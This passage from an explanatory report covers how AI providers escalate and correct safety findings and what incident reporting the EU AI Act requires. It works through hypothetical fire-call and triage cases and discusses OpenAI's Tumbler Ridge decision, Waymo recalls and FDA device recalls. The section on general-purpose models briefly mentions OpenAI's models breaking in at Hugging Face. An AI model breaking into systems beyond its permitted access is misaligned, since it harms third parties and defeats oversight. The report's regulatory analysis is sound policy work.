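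The word "imminent" also made a referral less likely. A person who plans an attack over several months may not be an imminent danger on any particular day, and this attack came eight months after the ban. A provider can reasonably require imminent danger before it calls the police immediately. Cases that seem credible but not imminent need a different response, such as a second review a few weeks later.

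Banning the account made such a review harder, because the company could no longer see what the user wrote there. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI later discovered another account. A ban enforces the company's rules, but it protects other people only if the user needed that account to do harm. The company could have checked for linked accounts after the ban instead of closing the case.

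OpenAI changed its position within weeks. After a meeting that ministers called disappointing, it told the Canadian government that it "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it discovered the account today. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) records that the company also promised further steps. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW (2026). British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that seven families have sued OpenAI and Altman for negligence.

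Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. People can also easily judge the decision too harshly in hindsight, because they know about this account but not about similar ones whose owners never hurt anyone. OpenAI could help outsiders judge its new rules by publishing how many accounts it refers, how often its reviewers disagree, and what the police find.

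### Why findings stall

Commercial pressure affects even people who don't intend to hide anything. Suppose suspending a product will certainly cost the company €200,000, while a fault in it will do €5 million of harm to patients. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will trace the harm to the company and make it pay, the expected cost of keeping the product in use is €100,000. A manager who considers only the company's finances will keep it in use. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected cost rises to €500,000 and the same manager will suspend the product.

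Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this problem formally in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. A vendor chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer then chooses how closely to monitor the system, and the regulator can punish the vendor only if there is evidence. If switching vendors would be expensive, the deployer has little use for evidence of faults, so it monitors less. The vendor then faces a lower risk of punishment and does less to prevent harm. It still meets the visible requirements, such as documentation, because otherwise it could not sell the product.

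In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it only to 37 per cent. Lower switching costs bring it to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The input values are illustrative, so the results don't measure how dangerous real products are. The direction of the effects is more informative. A hospital that could realistically change vendors has more reason to report faults, and the vendor has more reason to listen.

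**Unclear ownership.** Rao and colleagues list organisational incentives and culture among the challenges that affect all kinds of monitoring, and treat who should monitor as an open question. A hospital may assume that the provider is checking for a change in laboratory units, while the provider assumes that the hospital would mention one. Inside the provider, the data team and the clinicians may each regard the change as the other's problem. Naming a person in writing for each check makes clear who is responsible, though the provider has to name someone else when that person leaves.

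Alarm fatigue can turn a well-meant trigger into a nuisance. Suppose the twelve hospitals together send one report of a dangerously wrong label a month when nothing unusual is happening, and a new fault would raise this to three. The provider can choose how many reports in a calendar month send a case to the review group:

| Reports needed in a month | False triggers a year | Chance of a trigger in a month with the fault |
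|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 3 | 80% |
| 3 | About 1 | 58% |
| 4 | About 1 in four years | 35% |

Three false alarms a year from one trigger are acceptable if it detects most faults within a month. But a company with forty such triggers would have about 120 false alarms a year, and the group would probably start to skim the files. The group should therefore review each trigger once a year and drop or tighten those that have never led to a finding, except the ones for deaths and other grave harms, because such harms are supposed to be rare.

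Legal caution slows findings in a less visible way. A lawyer may advise engineers not to write that the software injured someone, because a court could later read it. The engineers then write "unexpected output in one case", and a busy executive sees no reason to hurry. Lawyers belong in the review group, since engineers can carelessly admit to something that nobody has established. The lawyers should be able to correct a statement about blame but not delay the case or remove facts from it. "The software read 4.1 in the wrong unit and gave the patient low priority" states a fact that an executive can act on and leaves legal liability open.

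### Ways around a blocked chain

An employee whose manager won't pass on a safety finding may have to report it another way. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report is true. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days, and give feedback within the following three months. A worker may also go straight to an authority. If her employer then dismisses her and she challenges the dismissal, the employer must prove it had other reasons. The directive protects going to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act.

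This protection covers only breaches of law, and some dangerous decisions break no law. If no law required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account, the directive would probably not have protected a European employee who called the police herself. The postponement of the high-risk rules also limits the protection, because staff can hardly report a breach of duties that do not yet apply. However, the directive already covers breaches of EU law on product safety and data protection.

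It is also slow. Three months is reasonable for investigating a falsified document, but the patients with the wrong lactate values needed help the same day. A provider's own channel should therefore let staff mark a concern as urgent and send it directly to the safety executive, or to a board member if the concern is about her. The optional channel in the draft standard comes close to this. It would have qualified staff with powers to investigate, escalate concerns to management in good time, and protect both those who report and those who investigate.

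The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. It lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with the office. The tool suits an engineer at a large model developer better than one at the triage company, whose complaint would normally go to a national authority. If her Member State has not yet set up that authority, she may have trouble finding anyone to receive her complaint.

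There is little direct evidence on how well these routes work for AI. In the Burnat and Davidson model, incident reports help because they give the regulator evidence that the vendor does not control. Real cases are less encouraging. More than a hundred people at Cruise knew about the dragging, but the DMV said it learned of it from another government agency. The disagreement among OpenAI's staff became public only after eight people had died. In both cases the information eventually got out of the company, but too late to prevent the harm.

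Independent safety functions could act earlier, if they have real power. The council of benefit recipients that opposed Amsterdam's welfare fraud model could only advise, so the pilot went ahead. Burnat and Davidson also cite research showing that auditors can come to serve the interests of the people they audit, and may then weaken oversight. An auditor who depends on the product team for information and on the chief executive for promotion is unlikely to give the board unwelcome news. Burnat and Davidson mention a proposal by the researcher Jonas Schuett for an internal audit team with direct access to the board.

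Such a team could start by checking a random sample of the cases the company closed. If one in fifty closed cases involved a real danger, a sample of 149 would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. At twenty minutes a file, the check would take about 50 hours. The auditors could report each wrongly closed case directly to the board and identify the level that closed it.

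## Correcting the system and reporting outside the company

Once an executive decides to act on a finding, the provider must choose a remedy and tell people outside the company. In this invented case, a company supplies software that ranks emergency calls for fire services, a use the AI Act lists as high-risk. The software turns each call into text and scores its urgency. Since the last update, it has missed words whenever a smoke alarm sounds in the background, so it gives some callers in burning houses a low priority.

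### Seven measures, from a warning to a recall

| Measure | What the company could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell dispatchers to ignore the score when they hear an alarm | A busy dispatcher may forget |
| Narrower use | Allow the software only for calls about floods and storm damage | Someone has to sort the calls first |
| Changed threshold | Treat a call as urgent from a score of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | More false emergencies tie up fire engines |
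| Earlier version | Go back to the software from before the update | The faults that the update repaired return |
| Suspension | Have dispatchers rank every call themselves for now | They may be slower, or too few |
| Withdrawal | Stop supplying the software to new customers | Existing customers keep using it |
| Recall | Disable the software at every fire service | Everyone loses whatever benefit it had |

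In the Act, withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. A recall means getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal alone does not protect people who call a fire service that already has the software. Suspending the system would protect them better.

The company can combine several measures. For example, it could warn dispatchers within the hour and return to the earlier version that evening, if it kept a copy. The robotaxi company Waymo apparently combined a recall with narrower use in June 2026. According to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), Waymo's software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and several cars drove into closed zones. Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars but continued normal service on surface streets.

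None of the seven measures changes a past decision. If recruitment software has wrongly rejected two hundred women, recalling the software does not reopen their applications, and the Act's rules on corrective action do not require the provider or the employer to do so.

### Who must act and who can order it

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authority.

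Read literally, the article requires a provider to correct its system only if the system breaks the rules. A provider whose software met every requirement but still endangered callers would only have to investigate and inform. This gap is small in practice. The technical requirements include risk management, so a provider that learns of an unacceptable risk can hardly claim that its system complies. Article 73 also requires corrective action after a serious incident.

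Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may present a risk. A fire service can therefore stop on suspicion, without waiting for the provider to agree. The article sets no conditions for starting again, which is a common omission. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping a system, and none with a complete account of when operation may resume. A fire service should agree on those conditions with the provider before it needs them, because dispatchers working without the software will be under pressure to switch it back on.

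If the provider does too little, the market surveillance authority can evaluate the system under Article 79. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days, or less if the law for that product sets a shorter limit. Unless the matter is urgent, the EU's general market surveillance law also gives the company at least 10 working days to respond before the order, so the two periods together can last five weeks.

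A company that misses the deadline faces a provisional ban, withdrawal or recall in that country. The authority notifies the European Commission and the other Member States, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. Authorities in the other Member States must then restrict the system too. *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires the notification to indicate whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard caused the problem. This matters to other providers because their systems may have the same fault if they followed that standard.

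Article 82 covers a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. It is valuable because a provider cannot use its certificate to dismiss evidence of harm. Suppose the call software meets every requirement but gives a slightly lower rank to people who stammer, because they take longer to say what is burning. After consulting the national body that protects the right concerned, the authority can order the company to remove the risk. The Act sets no maximum period for doing so under this article, and the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

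### The reporting clock

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its system caused it or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The deadlines are outer limits:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if a person has died, and in that case the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link
- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

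The reporting period starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear whether a deployer's knowledge can start the period for a provider that does not yet know of the incident. The European Commission counts from the provider's awareness in one passage of its draft incident guidance, but writes "provider/deployer" in another.

Suppose a woman dies in a house fire late on Sunday 5 March 2028, after the software gave her call a low priority. On Monday, a supervisor at the fire service listens to the recording, sees the score and concludes that the software probably delayed the fire engine. She writes to the provider's support desk on Tuesday morning. An employee opens the ticket six days later, on Monday 13 March.

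| The clock starts when | Date | Deadline for this death | Deadline if the limit were two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire service becomes aware | 6 March | 16 March | 8 March |
| The ticket reaches the provider | 7 March | 17 March | 9 March |
| Someone at the provider opens it | 13 March | 23 March | 15 March |

When the employee opens the ticket, the provider has three days left to report the incident if the time limit runs from when the fire service learned of it, and ten if it runs from when the provider did. In the first case, if the limit were two days, the provider could have broken the law five days before any of its staff read about the incident.

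The better reading is that the provider's deadline runs from when the provider itself becomes aware of the incident. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase as the deadlines, "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer", for whoever sends an incomplete first report. There it must mean a deployer that has taken over the reporting, and it probably means the same in the deadlines. The argument for also counting from the deployer's awareness is that the legislators must have had a reason to add the deployer, since EU device law has the same limits of 15, 10 and 2 days but counts only from the manufacturer's awareness. The deployer's power to take over the reporting explains that addition well enough.

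This still leaves open whether a company becomes aware when a message arrives or when somebody reads it. Arrival is the fairer test, because otherwise a provider could gain time by neglecting its inbox. The deadline would then be 17 March, a day later than on the strictest reading. The provider should treat 16 March as the deadline to avoid the dispute. It is allowed to send an incomplete report, so it could write on 13 March that a woman has died, that version 4.2 gave her call a low score, that a smoke alarm may have been the cause, and that it has gone back to version 4.1.

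Under the draft's 24-hour rule for unanswered messages, the provider's reporting duties would pass to the fire service on Wednesday 8 March. The fire service's deadline would be 16 March on any reading, because it has known since Monday. Few fire services will be aware of this. The draft also does not settle whether an automatic "we have received your message" counts as an answer. It should not, because it is sent without anyone at the provider reading the message.

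### Who learns of it

| Who hears | From whom | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The deployer | Any serious incident, immediately, and any risk without undue delay |
| Other deployers and distributors | The provider | That the system breaks the rules, and what the provider is doing about it |
| The authority where the incident happened | The provider, and separately the deployer | The incident, and from the provider its corrective action |
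| The body that certified the system, if there is one | The provider | The risk, its cause and the correction |
| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | The authority | Any reported infringement of rights |
| The European Commission | The authority | Every serious incident |

The authority should hear from the fire service within days even if the provider never opens the ticket, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the authority as well. But the authority's seven-day deadline for taking appropriate measures starts when the provider reports. If the provider reports on the last permissible day, the deadline falls on 23 March or 30 March, depending on the reading, which is 18 or 25 days after the death. An authority that has already received the supervisor's message can and should act much sooner.

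The table does not list the dead woman's family because neither Article 20 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the people harmed, or their relatives, that an AI system may have played a part. Unless national law requires it, the family will depend on the fire service to be honest with them.

Some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to the Omnibus text published by the Future of Life Institute, this applies to most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If recruitment software from a company represented in Ireland discriminates against applicants in Portugal, the AI Office will tell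 the Irish authority, but the Omnibus does not require it to tell the Portuguese one.

### Overlapping laws and what falls between them

Article 73 narrows the duty for providers that already report incidents under other laws. Makers of medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and everything else under device law. The same applies to providers of systems for listed uses if other EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. The Commission's draft applies this exception broadly:

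| System | Other reporting law | What remains under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Device law | Rights only |
| Safety systems for electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure | The critical entities directive and NIS2, the cybersecurity directive | Rights only, in the draft's view |
| Credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance | DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Rights only, in the draft's view, for financial entities |
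| Lifts and toys | Their own product laws | All serious incidents, possibly reported twice |
| Recruitment, education, ranking of fire calls | Usually none | All serious incidents |

For physical harm from medical devices, the arrangement leaves no obvious gap, and device law even covers some events that could have led to harm. But it can divide a single problem between two reports. If X-ray software misses more tumours in Black women, the missed tumours go into device reports and the discrimination goes into a report under the AI Act. A Member State can choose which authority receives the reports about fundamental rights. Ideally it would choose the one that already reads the device reports, or at least require the two authorities to compare their files.

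Infrastructure is more worrying. The other laws set short deadlines. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. But these laws mainly cover disruption to services. Suppose software that controls a city's traffic lights gives pedestrians too little time at one crossing, and a car kills a man there. Traffic keeps moving, so there may be nothing to report under either directive. Under the draft's interpretation, the AI Act wouldn't require a report of his death either.

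Article 73 doesn't support that result, because it exempts *providers* subject to equivalent duties, whereas the draft applies the exemption by sector. A city's traffic authority may have to report under NIS2, but the company that wrote the software for its traffic lights may not. In that case, the exemption shouldn't cover the company. The draft also contradicts itself. Elsewhere in it, the Commission asks for an initial report within two days when it is unclear whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible. If providers of infrastructure systems had to report only infringements of rights, that deadline would apply to almost nothing.

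The gap is smaller in finance, because most of the harm from credit scores is to people's rights. The Commission's examples of cases that remain reportable include loan refusals based on postcode and a scoring tool that infers hereditary conditions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums. Whether a provider would report a single such case again depends on the disputed condition of scale.

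### A different duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed number of days. OpenAI told the EU authorities about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but Bastians and Herbosch warn that providers may not have to report future incidents. One difficulty is that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, while Article 55 applies the term to models.

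The uncertainty has already had practical effects. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI sent no formal report about another incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation even when a company does report. The rules for high-risk systems at least list the harms that must be reported and set a reporting deadline in days.

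### What recalls of medical devices show

The AI Act's duties have yet to start, so the best evidence on correction comes from the United States. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

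Of the 182 recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of this could be an illusion, since a device cleared last year can't have had a late recall yet. But Lee and colleagues also give survival estimates, which allow for differences in follow-up:

| Time since clearance | Devices never recalled | Newly recalled per year, on average |
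|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 3.4 points |
| 3 years | 93.5% | 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 91.8% | 0.9 points |

The risk of a first recall is highest in the first year and falls afterwards. A hospital that can monitor closely for only a limited time should do so straight after installation. It should not stop too early, because Ren and colleagues report a median of 458 days (about 15 months) from authorisation to recall.

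Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. If 4 in 100 validated devices were recalled, about 10 in 100 of the others would be. Ren and colleagues found that devices with missing information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall hazard of those with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. The two teams measured evidence and recalls differently, and their ranges overlap. Together, the results make it likely, but not certain, that better testing before release prevents some recalls.

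A recall is also a sign that somebody found the fault. Companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. The study suggests that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also sell more devices and employ more people to look for faults, in which case some devices from smaller, unlisted companies have faults that nobody has found.

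At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An unresolved recall may only be waiting for the FDA to close the file, or some hospitals may still have the faulty version. Neither study checked whether the corrections worked.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus. Waymo told the agency that it finished updating the software in all affected cars on 17 November, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). Under American law, a recall can be a software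 update, so the cars stayed on the road.

Almost a year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes the original defect, in which the cars could slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete.

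So the fix did not end the violations. We can't tell whether it reduced their rate, because the published information doesn't include how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. If they illegally passed 20 buses in 5,000 encounters before the update and 30 in 15,000 after it, the rate would have halved, from 4 to 2 per thousand, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. If the number of encounters had stayed the same, the rate would have risen by half. Waymo can calculate the real rates from its records, and NHTSA should ask it to publish them.

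Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because a citation requires a police officer or a camera to catch the car, and schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion about the fix.

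### Checking that a fix works

The provider of the fire-call software can do better by deciding what result would count as success before it releases the correction. It starts with recorded calls in which an alarm sounds. Suppose the faulty version gave a dangerously low score to 6 per cent of them. The company runs the corrected version on 300 such calls and finds no dangerously low scores, whereas the faulty version would have produced about 18. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The developers must not have used these 300 calls while repairing the software, because otherwise the correction may work on those calls and few others.

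The company then has to find out whether the repair broke anything. It can run both versions on 5,000 ordinary calls and have experienced dispatchers review only those on which the two disagree:

| Result | Calls |
|---|---|
| Both versions give the same priority | 4,880 |
| Only the corrected version is right | 90 |
| Only the old version is right | 30 |

At ten minutes a call, reviewing the 120 disagreements takes 20 hours, while reviewing all 5,000 calls would take more than 800. The corrected version is clearly better overall, but the 30 calls it gets wrong matter more than the total. If four of them are real fires that the old version ranked as urgent, the repair has replaced one danger with another. This comparison does not reveal calls that both versions get wrong, so the dispatchers should also review a small random sample of the calls on which the versions agree.

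While fire services rank calls by hand, the corrected software can run in parallel without anyone acting on its scores. The company then brings it back into use at one fire service before the others, and checks the version number at every site to confirm that the correction is installed.

Waiting to see whether anyone else dies is a poor way to test a repair. If the fault killed one person a year across all customers, a year without a death would have a 37 per cent chance of occurring even if the repair had done nothing. Three years without a death would be needed to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all. Dangerously low scores are far more common than deaths. If reviewers found ten a month before the repair and search just as thoroughly after it, nine days without one give the same confidence.

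### When a fix needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's technical requirements. The European Commission notes in its answers to common questions that a substantial modification may require a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

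A warning to dispatchers is not a substantial modification under this definition, and returning to a version that has already passed the assessment normally isn't either. A new threshold isn't one if the original assessment covered a range that includes it. Retraining the speech-to-text component probably is, unless the provider described that kind of retraining in advance. Limiting the software to floods and storm damage literally changes its purpose, but an authority would have little reason to demand a new assessment before the company narrows the software's use.

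For most listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a well-prepared company can repeat it fairly quickly. Many medical devices must be assessed by an outside body, which takes longer. In either case, the provider should not leave the faulty version running in the meantime. It can suspend the system or return to the earlier version the same day, then release the repaired version once it passes the assessment.

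If a fire service deploys a system and its own engineers make a substantial change to the scoring, Article 25 makes the fire service the provider of that system. It then has to assess the software and report serious incidents, and it probably won't have planned for either.

The exemption for older systems also gives some providers a reason to choose a weak repair, because a company that sold its system before the Act's start date could patch it lightly and stay outside the Act, while a proper redesign would subject it to every duty at once. Providers that supply public authorities, such as fire services, can delay this choice only until August 2030.
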